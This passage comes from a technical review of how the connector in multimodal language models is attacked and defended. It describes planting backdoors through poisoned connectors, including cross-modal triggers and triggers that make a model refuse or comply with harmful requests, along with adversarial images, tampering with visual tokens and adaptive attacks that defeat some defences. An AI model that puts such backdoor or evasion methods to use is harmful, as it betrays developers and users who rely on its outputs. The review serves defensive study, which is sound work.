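None of the four teams reports results on a model released in 2026. The newest commercial targets are GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude 4.5, which Anthropic released that autumn in several versions. Li, Yang and colleagues don't say which one they used. The robot models date from 2024 and 2025, and the video models are older.

The age of the targets matters because the surrogates work best against models with related parts. IPGA and I2V-MLLM both use Q-Formers, which most recent open models have replaced with MLPs. The four teams also did not test encoder-free models such as Gemma-4 12B, which have no separate connector for a surrogate to match.

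## What can a poisoned connector do?

Unlike the attacks described so far, poisoning the connector changes the model's weights. The attacker plants a backdoor in them, so that the model behaves normally until it receives a particular kind of input and then does what the attacker chose.

Wang and colleagues study the supply-chain version of this attack, in which a developer builds a multimodal model from separate parts. The encoder and language model are clean and come from their official sources, but the connector comes from an attacker who trained it for that pair. The attacker has every weight of the finished model because the other two parts are public. After deployment, the attacker only sends inputs through the normal interface.

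### A region that triggers a phrase

The models in the study accept several kinds of input, such as images and audio, and use connectors to translate them for the language model. The attacker plants the backdoor with one kind of input and can later trigger it with another. For example, an attacker who used images to plant the backdoor could still trigger it in a finished service that accepted only audio.

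To plant the backdoor, the attacker makes a few dozen altered copies of one example, such as a photograph, and trains the connector until the model answers every copy with a fixed phrase, "This is a backdoor". Clean examples in the same training run keep the connector's other behaviour close to the original. Because the copies resemble each other, their connector outputs lie close together, and the phrase becomes tied to a small region of the output space.

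The attacker later changes the pixels of an ordinary image until the connector's output falls into that region. This second step is a connector-targeted image attack whose target the attacker has already built into the weights. The attacker must also send the same prompt used with the poisoned examples.

The region is easy to reach in PandaGPT, the main test model. For a backdoor planted with an image, outputs for ordinary images had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to the target, and outputs for audio averaged 0.23. Optimisation raised both above 0.99.

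### Success rates on three models

Wang and colleagues tested PandaGPT, NExT-GPT and ChatBridge. ChatBridge has a query-based connector, like the Q-Former. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the whole target phrase, at the largest perturbation budgets.

| Model | Backdoor planted with | Triggered by images | Triggered by audio | Triggered by text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
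| PandaGPT | Images | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| PandaGPT | Audio | 74.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| PandaGPT | Text | 92.5 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| NExT-GPT | Images | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| NExT-GPT | Audio | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| NExT-GPT | Text | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| ChatBridge | Images | 100.0 | 61.0 | – |
| ChatBridge | Audio | 89.0 | 100.0 | – |

Only the image tests use inputs that an attacker could clearly upload. In the text tests, the attacker changes the encoder's vector for a sentence, and there may be no sentence that produces the changed vector. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the test a diagnostic. ChatBridge has no text results because its text goes straight to the language model, as it does in most multimodal models. In the audio tests, the attacker changes features computed from a recording, and the paper doesn't show that a sound file could produce the changed features.

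The image results depend on a budget of 32/255, four times the usual 8/255. Smaller budgets give a different picture.

| Model | Backdoor planted with | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | Images | 92.5 | 96.5 | 99.5 |
| PandaGPT | Audio | 1.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 |
| PandaGPT | Text | 14.5 | 66.0 | 92.5 |
| NExT-GPT | Images | 83.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| NExT-GPT | Audio | 10.0 | 59.0 | 96.0 |
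| NExT-GPT | Text | 33.0 | 87.0 | 99.0 |
| ChatBridge | Images | 73.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| ChatBridge | Audio | 7.0 | 41.0 | 89.0 |

At the standard budget of 8/255, images still trigger a backdoor planted with images in most cases, but they trigger one planted with audio or text only 1.5% to 33% of the time. The cross-modal claim, the novel part of the study, is therefore weak for images at this budget.

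Audio triggered ChatBridge's image backdoor in only 61% of attempts, or 66% if any reply containing the word "backdoor" counts. The attack also took 12,000 optimisation steps per input on ChatBridge, compared with 500 on the other two models. Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatBridge's connector is harder to steer across modalities because it uses separate queries for each kind of input.

The number of test inputs is also uncertain. The paper reports 3,000 per setting, but every ChatBridge rate is a whole percentage. That would be extremely unlikely with 3,000 inputs, but 100 inputs would always produce whole percentages. With 100 inputs, the 61% rate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

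All three models date from 2023. A cross-modal backdoor also requires a model whose connector maps several kinds of input into a shared space. In a model like LLaVA-1.5, only images pass through the connector, so the attacker would have to use images both to plant the backdoor and to trigger it.

### Comparison with a clean connector

An attacker may not need the backdoor. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues left PandaGPT's connector clean and used ordinary PGD to optimise each input for the target phrase. This worked for 81.5% of images, 98.5% of audio inputs and 99.2% of text embeddings. With the connector poisoned through images, the rates were 99.5%, 99.2% and 99.4%. Poisoning added 18 percentage points for images and less than one for audio and text.

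Wang and colleagues argue that the baseline is less practical because it needs repeated feedback from the deployed model. But in their scenario, the attacker supplies the connector and has local copies of the encoder and the language model, so the attacker could publish a clean connector and still run PGD locally. A better optimiser might also close much of the gap for images, since the end-to-end attack VMA averaged about 90% success on four other open models without any poisoning.

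Poisoning does reduce the computation needed for the later step, since the attacker can optimise an input without computing gradients through the language model. It may also help the attacker if the developer later trains the connector on private data. The attacker then no longer has the exact weights, but the backdoor largely survived such training in the study's repair tests. Nobody has tested whether adversarial images made for a clean connector would survive the training equally well.

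However, this backdoor is less flexible than an end-to-end attack, in which the attacker can choose a new reply for every image. The backdoor produces one phrase, fixed during training, and only with the matching prompt. The study includes no tests with other prompts. An attacker who sends both the image and the prompt also receives the reply, and gains nothing unless it affects someone else. It could do so, for example, in a moderation system that uses a model to decide whether to publish an uploaded picture, but the attacker would have to know the system's prompt when training the connector.

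### Triggers that need no optimisation

Older backdoors use a fixed trigger. Lyu, Pang and colleagues introduced the best-known one for connectors in *TrojVLM* (2024). They trained only BLIP-2's Q-Former, on a mixture of normal examples and examples whose pictures contained a 20 × 20 pixel square. The captions for those pictures contained an extra word, sentence or web address at a random position. The finished model describes ordinary pictures normally, and when the square is present it still describes the picture but inserts the attacker's text.

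The square covers less than 0.8% of the image, and barely visible noise patterns also worked. The inserted text appeared in 97.5% to 99.7% of replies to triggered images across captioning and question answering. On ordinary COCO images, the backdoored models had caption scores of 135.8 to 136.8, compared with 134.7 for the clean model, so a developer who checked caption quality would not have noticed the backdoor.

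A fixed trigger is in some ways more dangerous than a region that the attacker has to reach by optimisation, because anyone can paste the square into any picture without having the model's weights or computing a gradient. This works on a poisoned connector but not a clean one, since a universal perturbation, one pattern meant to work on every image, never produced the target phrase on the clean PandaGPT. Such a trigger works only in images, however.

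Wang and colleagues report that TrojVLM succeeded only 39% of the time on PandaGPT, far below their own attack, but this probably reflects the test conditions more than TrojVLM itself. They gave TrojVLM the same data and computing budget as their own method, which needs only one poisoned example and its altered copies. TrojVLM has to learn to recognize a square across many different pictures, so it may need more varied data. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of 99.8% to 100% for TrojVLM on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL.

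Connector poisoning also works on Qwen3-VL, a recent model with DeepStack routes. Yang and colleagues planted six kinds of backdoor in its connector, and each succeeded at least 95.7% of the time in both tasks they tested.

TrojVLM assumes the attacker has the training data. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), a follow-up, VLOOD, removes this requirement by training on data from a different source.

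A backdoor can do more than insert a phrase. *ProjLens* (2026) describes four backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, each created by training only the connector.

| Trigger | Behaviour | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole image | Refuse the request | 91.8% |
| Colour patch in a fixed place | Add a sentence to the reply | 98.3% |
| Small icon in a random place | Describe a different picture | 97.0% |
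| Oil-painting style | Comply with harmful requests | 82.0% |

The icon backdoor makes the model misperceive an image, a result that image attackers work hard to achieve. But poisoning doesn't always succeed. *ProjLens* reports success rates of 1.5% for triggering refusals with a small patch and 7.7% for triggering them with noise in one part of the image.

### How normal a poisoned connector looks

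A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the developer doesn't notice it. Wang and colleagues found that PandaGPT's poisoned connectors never produced the target phrase on unmodified inputs, and caption scores did not fall. They tested each connector only on the kind of input used to poison it, so they did not check whether the connector poisoned with images produces the phrase on ordinary audio.

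Counting target phrases in the model's output can also miss a partial effect. In *ProjLens*, the refusal backdoor raised the probability of the refusal text on clean images from 13.3% to 50.9%, although the model still answered normally. This probability is normalised for length, so it is not the chance that the whole text appears. The baseline was the original model rather than one trained on the same data without triggers, so ordinary training may account for part of the rise. A defender could look for such shifts, but would first have to guess the attacker's text.

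*ProjLens* also offers an explanation for the shift. The poisoned connector moves nearly every visual token in the same direction, which for the refusal backdoor points towards words such as "I" and "m", the start of "I'm sorry". Each token moves roughly in proportion to the length of its encoder vector. The trigger would then work by changing the lengths of some vectors, while the tokens of clean images move too little to change the reply. The correlation between length and movement is above 0.95, but no experiment changed the lengths alone to test whether they cause the refusals.

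Wang and colleagues cite the similarity between poisoned and clean weights as further evidence of stealth. Their cosine similarity was 0.998 for the image backdoor and above 0.97 for the audio and text backdoors. These figures make the weights seem closer to identical than they are. The total size of the change was 6.4% of the size of the original weights for images, 23.8% for audio and 21.4% for text.

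Similarity to the clean connector also gives a poisoned one only limited protection from detection. A developer who has the clean connector can compare the files directly and spot even one changed number. Without the clean connector, a developer can't compute the similarity at all. A small change would help the attacker mainly against someone who expects an honest, further-trained version of a known connector and checks for a suspiciously large change.

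### Repairing the weights

The most obvious repair is to train the connector further on clean data in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. Another is fine-pruning, which removes parts of the connector that seem inactive or suspicious and sometimes adds more training afterward. Wang and colleagues tried both on PandaGPT's image backdoor. They scored captions with SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions. The score was about 0.185 before any repair.

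| Repair | Caption score | Images | Audio | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch of training | 0.175 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 10 epochs | 0.191 | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 20 epochs | 0.188 | 81.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Prune 20% | 0.173 | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Prune 30% | 0.171 | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Prune 40% | 0.165 | 4.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

Twenty epochs (passes through the training data) barely affected the attack through audio, and the attack through images still worked four times out of five. Pruning had almost no effect up to 30%, but at 40% it nearly removed the backdoor for images.

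Wang and colleagues conclude that existing defences cannot neutralise the attack without substantially damaging the model, but the last row only weakly supports this. The caption score fell by 11%, which many developers would accept to remove a known backdoor, and a little clean training afterwards might recover some of the loss. They also tested nothing above 40%, although audio and text still worked in 15% and 25% of cases.

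Two repairs from autumn 2026 use the connector's weights from before the suspicious training and do better on other backdoors. Yang and colleagues' OrthoPurify subtracts the old weights from the new ones to find what the training changed. It then trains for a few steps on clean examples (64 in the main tests) to find which directions a clean update would take. Most directions in the two updates differ by less than 30°, but a backdoored update also has one that is more than 70° from every direction in the clean update, and OrthoPurify removes it.

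Suppose training moved one row of the connector from (1, 1) to (4, 5), an update of (3, 4), and clean training changes only the first number. The direction (0, 1) is then perpendicular to the clean direction, (1, 0). Removing the part of the update along (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), so the repaired row is (4, 1) and keeps everything the connector learned along the clean direction.

The repair cut the success rate of all six backdoors to 0% on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, in captioning and in question answering. The largest drop in question-answering accuracy was 8.8 points, for VLOOD on LLaVA-1.5. Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions. The repair still worked once they lowered the threshold for a suspicious angle from 50° to 20°.

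*Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other repair. It slightly rescales the connector's internal channels to find those whose disturbance harms clean answers most, then resets those channels to their old weights. After this repair, no backdoor in captioning succeeded more than 1.7% of the time. Much of this effect may come from resetting channels, regardless of which ones are chosen. A baseline labelled "random", apparently the same repair with randomly chosen channels, cut the success rate of a patch backdoor on LLaVA-1.5 from 99.4% to 0.7%. The choice of channels mattered more on Qwen3-VL, where the same baseline left a 53.5% success rate.

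The two papers disagree sharply about plain training on clean data. Both give the success rate that remains on LLaVA-1.5 in captioning.

| Backdoor | Yang and colleagues | Liu, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet (patch) | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| TrojVLM (patch) | 96.1% | 93.5% |
| Blended (pattern over the whole image) | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| ISSBA (hidden pattern, different for each image) | 83.6% | 1.8% |
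| VLOOD | 28.3% | 98.7% |

Four of the six results differ by 70 points or more, even though the model is the same and the attacks are nominally the same. Details such as the learning rate or the share of poisoned examples must matter a great deal, so the finding that 20 epochs fail on PandaGPT may not hold for other training settings.

Neither paper tests the cross-modal backdoor. It might leave a different trace in the weights, because its training penalises drift from the clean connector and ties the phrase to one example instead of a visible pattern. Both repairs also need clean earlier weights. A developer who downloads a stranger's modified version of a public connector can get those weights, but could just use the public connector instead. If the stranger trained the connector from scratch, there are no clean weights to compare with or restore.

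### Altering the image before the model reads it

A developer can also process every incoming image without changing the connector. Wang and colleagues tested this with their largest image budget. JPEG compression stopped the attack completely at all three quality levels they tried, and so did a moderate blur. Reducing the number of brightness levels worked only at its strongest setting. With 64 levels instead of 256, the attack still succeeded 98.9% of the time.

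They then let the attacker include the same processing in the optimisation. The success rate returned to 93.0% for JPEG at quality 75 and to 82.5% at quality 30. It reached at least 97% with blur and about 99% with fewer brightness levels. The adapted attacker has to know which processing the developer uses, and the paper doesn't test a wrong guess. Many websites recompress uploaded pictures, so an attacker who ignored recompression would often fail even without a deliberate defence.

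### Do developers use strangers' connectors?

The supply-chain attack requires a developer to install a connector from an untrusted source. Wang and colleagues describe assembling multimodal models from pretrained parts as widespread, which is plainly true for encoders and language models. Their examples of separately released connectors are PandaGPT, NExT-GPT and LLaVA, but in all three cases the model's own developers published the connector. None of the papers discussed here documents a developer taking a connector from an unrelated third party, or a poisoned connector in circulation.

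Such reuse is probably rare. A connector fits only one pair of encoder and language model, and someone who wants PandaGPT can download the official connector. LLaVA's connector-only weights are a starting point for more training, and developers normally update the language model during that training too. Wang and colleagues concede that adapting the language model may weaken their attack, but they did not test this.

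The closest evidence concerns LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes that customise a language model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and similar hubs host hundreds of thousands of community-made adapters, and that users often deploy them after only a quick check. Developers are evidently willing to install small components from strangers, but whether they do so with connectors is still a guess.

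An attacker can also poison a connector without distributing one. Developers adapt models to new tasks by training the connector on extra data, and *ProjLens* assumes that the attacker controls only part of that data. The developer then unknowingly plants the backdoor by training with the standard loss. There was one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. That many would be hard to slip into a carefully checked dataset, but it is more plausible for data that a company collects from the web or buys from a labelling service. Yang and colleagues add that developers often outsource the training itself, which would give a dishonest contractor full control over the connector.

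## Which defences protect the connector, and against which attacks?

A defence can correct only changes made before the point where it acts, so cleaning an image cannot undo later changes to the visual tokens. Encrypting the tokens doesn't help if the image was adversarial from the start. Most published experiments concern images. Zhang, Hu and colleagues flipped tokens in transit and call for defences of that link, but they test none.

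### Training the connector on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers attack a model during training and teach it to withstand the attack. Lu, Pang and colleagues apply this to the connector in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025). They first called their method ProEAT and renamed it E²AT in a later version of the paper.

The training alternates between two steps. First, PGD searches for pixel changes of at most 8/255 that move the visual tokens as far as possible, which is a connector-targeted image attack. Then training adjusts the connector's weights $\theta$ to shrink that movement:

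$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert P_\theta(\varphi(x+\delta))-P_\theta(\varphi(x))\rVert_2^2 .$$

Suppose the connector adds two encoder features, $z = w_1a + w_2b$, and both weights are 1. The clean features are (1, 1), so $z$ is 2. The attack changes them to (1, 3), which raises $z$ to 4 and gives a loss of 4. If training lowers $w_2$ to 0.5, the clean and attacked outputs become 1.5 and 2.5, and the loss falls to 1. The connector is less sensitive to the attack, but it also passes on less of the real information $b$ carries about the image. A connector that gave the same tokens for every image would have a loss of zero, so the training also needs an objective that rewards correct answers.

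The full method trains the language model together with the connector. PGD optimises the image towards a harmful reply, and a second attack optimises a string of text added to the prompt. One loss trains the model to refuse the attacked requests, and another trains it to answer ordinary requests normally. The loss with the larger running average gets more weight. For example, averages of 3 and 1 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

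Lu and colleagues compare connector training with Robust CLIP, which retrains the encoder so that it maps perturbed images to nearly the same vectors as clean ones. The first two columns of results give attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Defence | FigStep | Query-relevant images | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% | 55% |
| Robust CLIP | 34% | 25% | 50% |
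| Connector training | 4% | 16% | 53% |

The ProEAT paper concludes that training the connector helps more than training the encoder. But neither attack in the comparison uses the optimised pixel noise that Robust CLIP, which trains the encoder, is meant to resist. FigStep writes a harmful request into the picture as text, and the other attack uses pictures related to the request. The ranking also varies between models. On mPLUG-Owl2, Robust CLIP's method cut FigStep's success rate from 32% to 4%, while the full ProEAT left it at 14%.

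Across five jailbreak methods, three of them based on text, the full version lowered the average success rate sharply on all three models.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.2% → 5.4% | 54.5% → 57.7% |
| Bunny-4B | 26.6% → 0.2% | 55.4% → 54.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 43.4% → 6.8% | 65.0% → 61.5% |

The abstract reports a 1% loss in clean accuracy, but the change ranges from a gain of 3.2 points to a loss of 3.5. The LLaVA figures are also inconsistent, since another table lists the connector-training attack rates above with an accuracy of 57.7% instead of 53%.

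Retraining the language model may account for much of the improvement. The best evidence that the connector also contributes comes from Bunny after one pass through the training data. The FigStep attack succeeded 32% of the time without the connector step, and 0% to 23% of the time in the other variants.

Of the attacks tested, BAP is the closest to an adversarial image attack, though it perturbs the image and the text together. On LLaVA, its successes fell from 68 to 2 out of 100 attempts. The first stage trains the connector against image attacks that target its output, but Lu and colleagues don't report how far such attacks can still move that output after training. A connector can't restore information that the encoder has lost. If an attacker makes the encoder produce the same vectors for a red coat as for a blue one, any connector will output the same tokens for both.

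### Smoothing and shifting the image

Training takes time and fixes the defence in the weights. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) instead processes each incoming image. The method builds on an observation about LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder cuts images into patches 14 pixels wide. Shifting an adversarial image sideways by 3 pixels, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the other, restored the correct answer, but shifting it by 14 pixels did not. A 14-pixel shift moves the contents of each patch intact to a neighbouring position, whereas a 3-pixel shift changes the mixture of pixels in every patch. The perturbation therefore seems to depend on where each pixel sits within its patch.

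SmoothShift picks one of three smoothing filters at random and then shifts, rotates or rescales the image. One filter averages each pixel's value with those of its neighbours that are within a set threshold of it. If a pixel's value is 104, its neighbours are 98, 101 and 180, and the threshold is 10, the new value is the average of 98, 101 and 104, which is 101. The 180 probably lies across an edge in the picture, so leaving it out keeps the edge sharp.

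In the main tests, the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know about the defence. It optimises the image on the model's answers, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The first row gives caption scores, and the other rows give accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | Clean, no defence | Clean, SmoothShift | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, SmoothShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO captions | 115.13 | 114.25 | 14.95 | 101.94 |
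| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TextVQA | 48.61 | 45.78 | 10.92 | 42.42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TextVQA | 71.10 | 66.88 | 4.36 | 56.16 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, TextVQA | 76.47 | 74.89 | 18.28 | 67.20 |

On clean images, SmoothShift lowers performance most on reading text, which depends on fine detail. Shifting, rotating or rescaling contributes more to the defence than smoothing. On attacked COCO images, these transformations alone gave a caption score of 93.95, and smoothing alone gave 65.30. With an attack budget of 32/255, the combined defence still scored 61.88, compared with 1.70 without it. It also gave the best caption scores of the 13 methods compared under eight attacks, including VEAttack, which targets the encoder. None of the eight attacks uses a loss on the connector's output. SmoothShift should weaken such an attack too, because the attack would also have to work through the patches.

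Chen and colleagues also tested R-LLaVA-G, a version of LLaVA trained for robustness. It scored 76.54 on attacked COCO images, but its accuracy on clean TextVQA images was only 25.26%, about half the original model's. SmoothShift looks better on both measures. But the comparison may not be fair, because attacks on a retrained model normally use that model's own weights, while the attacks on SmoothShift were not designed to counter the defence.

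The earlier results overstate how well SmoothShift protects against an attacker who knows it is in use. Chen and colleagues let the attacker sample several random configurations of SmoothShift at each step and optimise the image against their average, a technique called expectation over transformation. The attack used exact gradients where they existed and an approximation for the filter's yes-or-no choice of neighbours. This partly defeated the defence on TextVQA, and sampling more configurations generally lowered accuracy further. Accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model, but that model scored only 14.88% at 2/255 and 10.92% at 4/255. In the tests on poisoned connectors, JPEG compression also failed against an attacker who knew it was in use.

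### Replacing a few pixels or tokens

Two other methods try to find the parts of an input that matter most to the attack. The first, SIGN, comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Guided Visual Perturbation Neutralization for LVLMs*. It begins by running a set of unlabelled images, 200 by default, through the encoder and averaging the length of the vectors at each patch position. The result is a map $P$ of where the encoder tends to respond strongly, whatever the picture shows. For a new image, SIGN gives every pixel $u$ the score

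$$q(u)=\lambda P(u)+(1-\lambda)A(u),$$

where $A(u)$ is how far the pixel differs from the median of its neighbourhood, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. It replaces the 0.5% of pixels with the highest scores by the average of their unselected neighbours, with a cap on how many it may replace in any one neighbourhood. In a 336 × 336 image, that is 564 pixels.

The tests covered two sizes each of LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InstructBLIP, so they included both MLP and Q-Former connectors. The attacks were meant to make the models give harmful answers, repeat themselves endlessly or name a fixed wrong label. SIGN stopped more than 87% of these attacks on average. In one comparison, the attack failed 30% of the time without a defence and 86% with SIGN. Processing an image took 0.16 seconds, and average success on ordinary tasks fell by at most half a percentage point.

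These results also suggest that the attacks were fragile, since SIGN changes only 0.5% of the pixels and leaves most of the perturbation in place. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not exhaustively test fully adaptive attackers, but argue that the selected pixels are hard to optimise against because they change with each image. However, an attacker who has the encoder can compute the same map. A map made from only 10 images had a cosine similarity of 0.928 to the default one and protected the model nearly as well.

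The second method acts after the connector. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, set short runs of an adversarial image's visual tokens to zero and found that most runs made no difference, while a few stopped the attack. Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), looks for those few tokens. Let $h_1$ be the language model's final internal vector before it writes its first word. Each visual token $e_j$ gets the score

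$$s_j=\bigl\lVert\nabla_{e_j}\lVert h_1\rVert_2\bigr\rVert_2,$$

which is high if a small change to the token would strongly change the length of $h_1$. GTM sets the top 5% to zero, or 29 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, and then lets the model answer.

GTM cut the average success rate of VMA, the end-to-end attack that forces an exact reply, from 90.5% to zero on Qwen2-VL, from 99.1% to 1.6% on Phi-3-Vision and from 99.6% to 1.3% on LLaVA-1.5. It raised the average response time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds and memory use from 15.7 to 17.0 GiB. A competing defence that redraws the image with a diffusion model was as effective against VMA, but took 7.22 seconds and damaged pictures containing text. The success rates count replies that meet the attacker's goal, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that the model describes the picture correctly.

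GTM is much weaker when the attacker's chosen reply begins with the same word as the model's normal reply. In that case 24.55% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 0.91% otherwise. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a reply that starts with an ordinary word such as "The". Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their scores rank the tokens correctly even when the first words match, so the assumptions may not hold well enough in practice. They leave adaptive attackers to future work.

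### Protecting visual tokens after the connector

Cleaning the image doesn't stop an attacker who alters the visual tokens afterwards. For any cleaning method $C$, the language model receives $P(\varphi(C(x)))+\Delta$, and $C$ has no influence on the attacker's change $\Delta$. Retraining the encoder or the connector doesn't help either, because the attacker can overwrite even perfect tokens.

GTM could in principle still work, since a server can run it on the tokens it receives. But the attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues flips 10% of the tokens, and GTM removes only 5%. Of the 1,225 tokens in an average OCRBench image, the attacker would flip 122 and GTM would remove 61, so 61 flipped tokens would remain even if every token GTM removed were a flipped one. GTM's developers tested it only on adversarial images.

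**Authenticated encryption** lets the server reject altered messages because each message carries a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. TLS 1.3 splits data into records of at most 16,384 bytes and adds about 22 bytes to each, so the 4.8 MB array for an average OCRBench image grows by less than 7 KB. Encrypting the array takes a few milliseconds on a modern processor, far less time than sending it. But the encryption protects the tokens only in transit.

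**Signed features** extend the protection to storage. The machine that runs the connector signs the array with a private key, and the language-model server checks the signature just before using the array. Besides the array, the signature should cover a fingerprint of the image, the model version and, for tokens that the server uses only once, a request number. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the signed tokens of a red coat with the validly signed tokens of a blue one. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, so the main burden is managing the keys. Signing doesn't stop phone owners from forging tokens if they can get the phone to sign them. Secure hardware that confirms the app is genuine would make this harder, but would exclude devices without it.

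**Shape and range checks** need no keys and take almost no time. A complete shape check prevents the crashes described earlier, and a length check would catch tokens set to zero or tokens with heavy Gaussian noise added. Sign flips pass both checks. The token (3, 4) and its sign-flipped version (−3, −4) both have two entries and a length of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. They also pass a rule that every entry must lie between −5 and 5. Shuffled tokens are even harder to catch because each one is genuine.

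None of the defence studies discussed here tests a detector of altered visual tokens, but one might work for LLaVA-1.5, whose connector ends with the step $z=W_2h+b_2$. The entries of $h$ come from GELU, so they can't be lower than about −0.17. $W_2$ is square, so if it has an inverse, the server can compute $h$ from any token it receives and check for entries below that limit. For example, if a one-number connector computes $z=2h+1$, a genuine token of 5 means that $h$ is 2. Flipping the token's sign to −5 would require $h$ to be −3, which GELU can't produce.

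This check would take about as much compute as running the connector's second matrix again. Rounding errors could make the result less clear, and the check would be weaker for connectors whose last matrix reduces the number of dimensions, because many values of $h$ then give the same token. An attacker could also evade the check by sending the real tokens of a different picture.

**Re-encoding on the server** stops dishonest clients from choosing arbitrary tokens, because the device sends the image instead and the server runs its own encoder and connector. An attacker on an unprotected link could still replace the image. The upload is usually smaller, but the server has to do the work that the split was meant to leave to the device, and it receives a picture that the user may have wanted to keep private.

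The server could save computation by re-encoding the images for only some requests. If it requires the image for a random 1 in 20 requests, a client who forges tokens in 20 requests has a $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, chance of escaping every check. For 100 forged requests, the chance is 0.6%. The server would have to tolerate small differences between the client's tokens and its own, because processors round numbers differently.

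### What a signature says about a connector's weights

A developer who downloads a connector can check the publisher's signature on the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's private key signed exactly these weights. The check would expose a file that an intruder altered on a download site, or a fake update sent to phones that store the encoder and connector.

A signature does not show that the weights are harmless. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker publishes the connector and can sign it. Getting the file from the model's own developers rules out that attacker, but honest developers may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data and signed the result. Someone with the full training records and data could repeat the training and compare the weights, but this is expensive, and even untampered runs rarely produce identical weights. A signature check at loading time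 also does not detect later changes, such as those made through vLLM's weight-update endpoint.

If a developer suspects that the weights have been tampered with, repairs that compare them with an earlier clean version are more useful. Image defences may help against some triggers. SmoothShift would probably disturb a trigger that relies on optimised pixel noise, but a coloured square of 20 × 20 pixels would survive a light blur and a shift of a few pixels. GTM might remove the square, since it touches at most 9 of LLaVA-1.5's patches, but the encoder also spreads information about the square to other tokens.

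### Defences and attacks compared

In the table, "tested" means one of the studies discussed above ran the experiment, and "inferred" means the answer is based only on how the defence works. The table has no column for output tampering because most of these defences act before the model writes its reply.

| Defence | Image attacks | Direct feature perturbation | Connector poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
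| Adversarial training of the connector (ProEAT, E²AT) | Tested on jailbreaks; inferred for connector-targeted attacks | Inferred: little or no protection | Not tested |
| Robust encoder training | Tested: helps, but can reduce clean accuracy | Inferred: no protection | Not tested |
| Uncompressed connector | Tested: removes one useful loss in some models; encoder attacks still work | Tested: MLP models still fail | Tested: backdoors still work |
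| SmoothShift | Tested: strong against uninformed attackers, partly defeated by informed ones | Inferred: no protection | Inferred: may disturb optimised triggers |
| SIGN | Tested: strong against existing attacks; no exhaustive adaptive test | Inferred: no protection | Not tested |
| GTM | Tested: strong, but weaker if the first word matches | Inferred: removes too few tokens | Inferred: may remove small visible triggers |
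| JPEG compression or blur | Tested with a poisoned connector (last column) | Inferred: no protection | Tested: stops optimised triggers until the attacker adapts |
| Authenticated encryption | Inferred: no protection | Inferred: protects the link, not the cache, client or host | Inferred: protects weights only in transit |
| Signed features | Inferred: no protection | Inferred: protects links and caches, not against a dishonest signer | Inferred: no protection |
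| Shape and length checks | Inferred: no protection | Inferred: catch crashes, zeros and large noise, but miss sign flips | Inferred: no protection |
| Re-encoding on the server | Inferred: no protection | Inferred: stops clients from writing tokens, but not a compromised server | Inferred: no protection if the server's connector is poisoned |
| Signed weights from a trusted source | Inferred: no protection | Inferred: no protection | Inferred: detects later changes to the file, not poisoned training |
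| Repair using earlier clean weights | Inferred: no protection | Inferred: no protection | Tested: removes several backdoors; cross-modal backdoor not tested |
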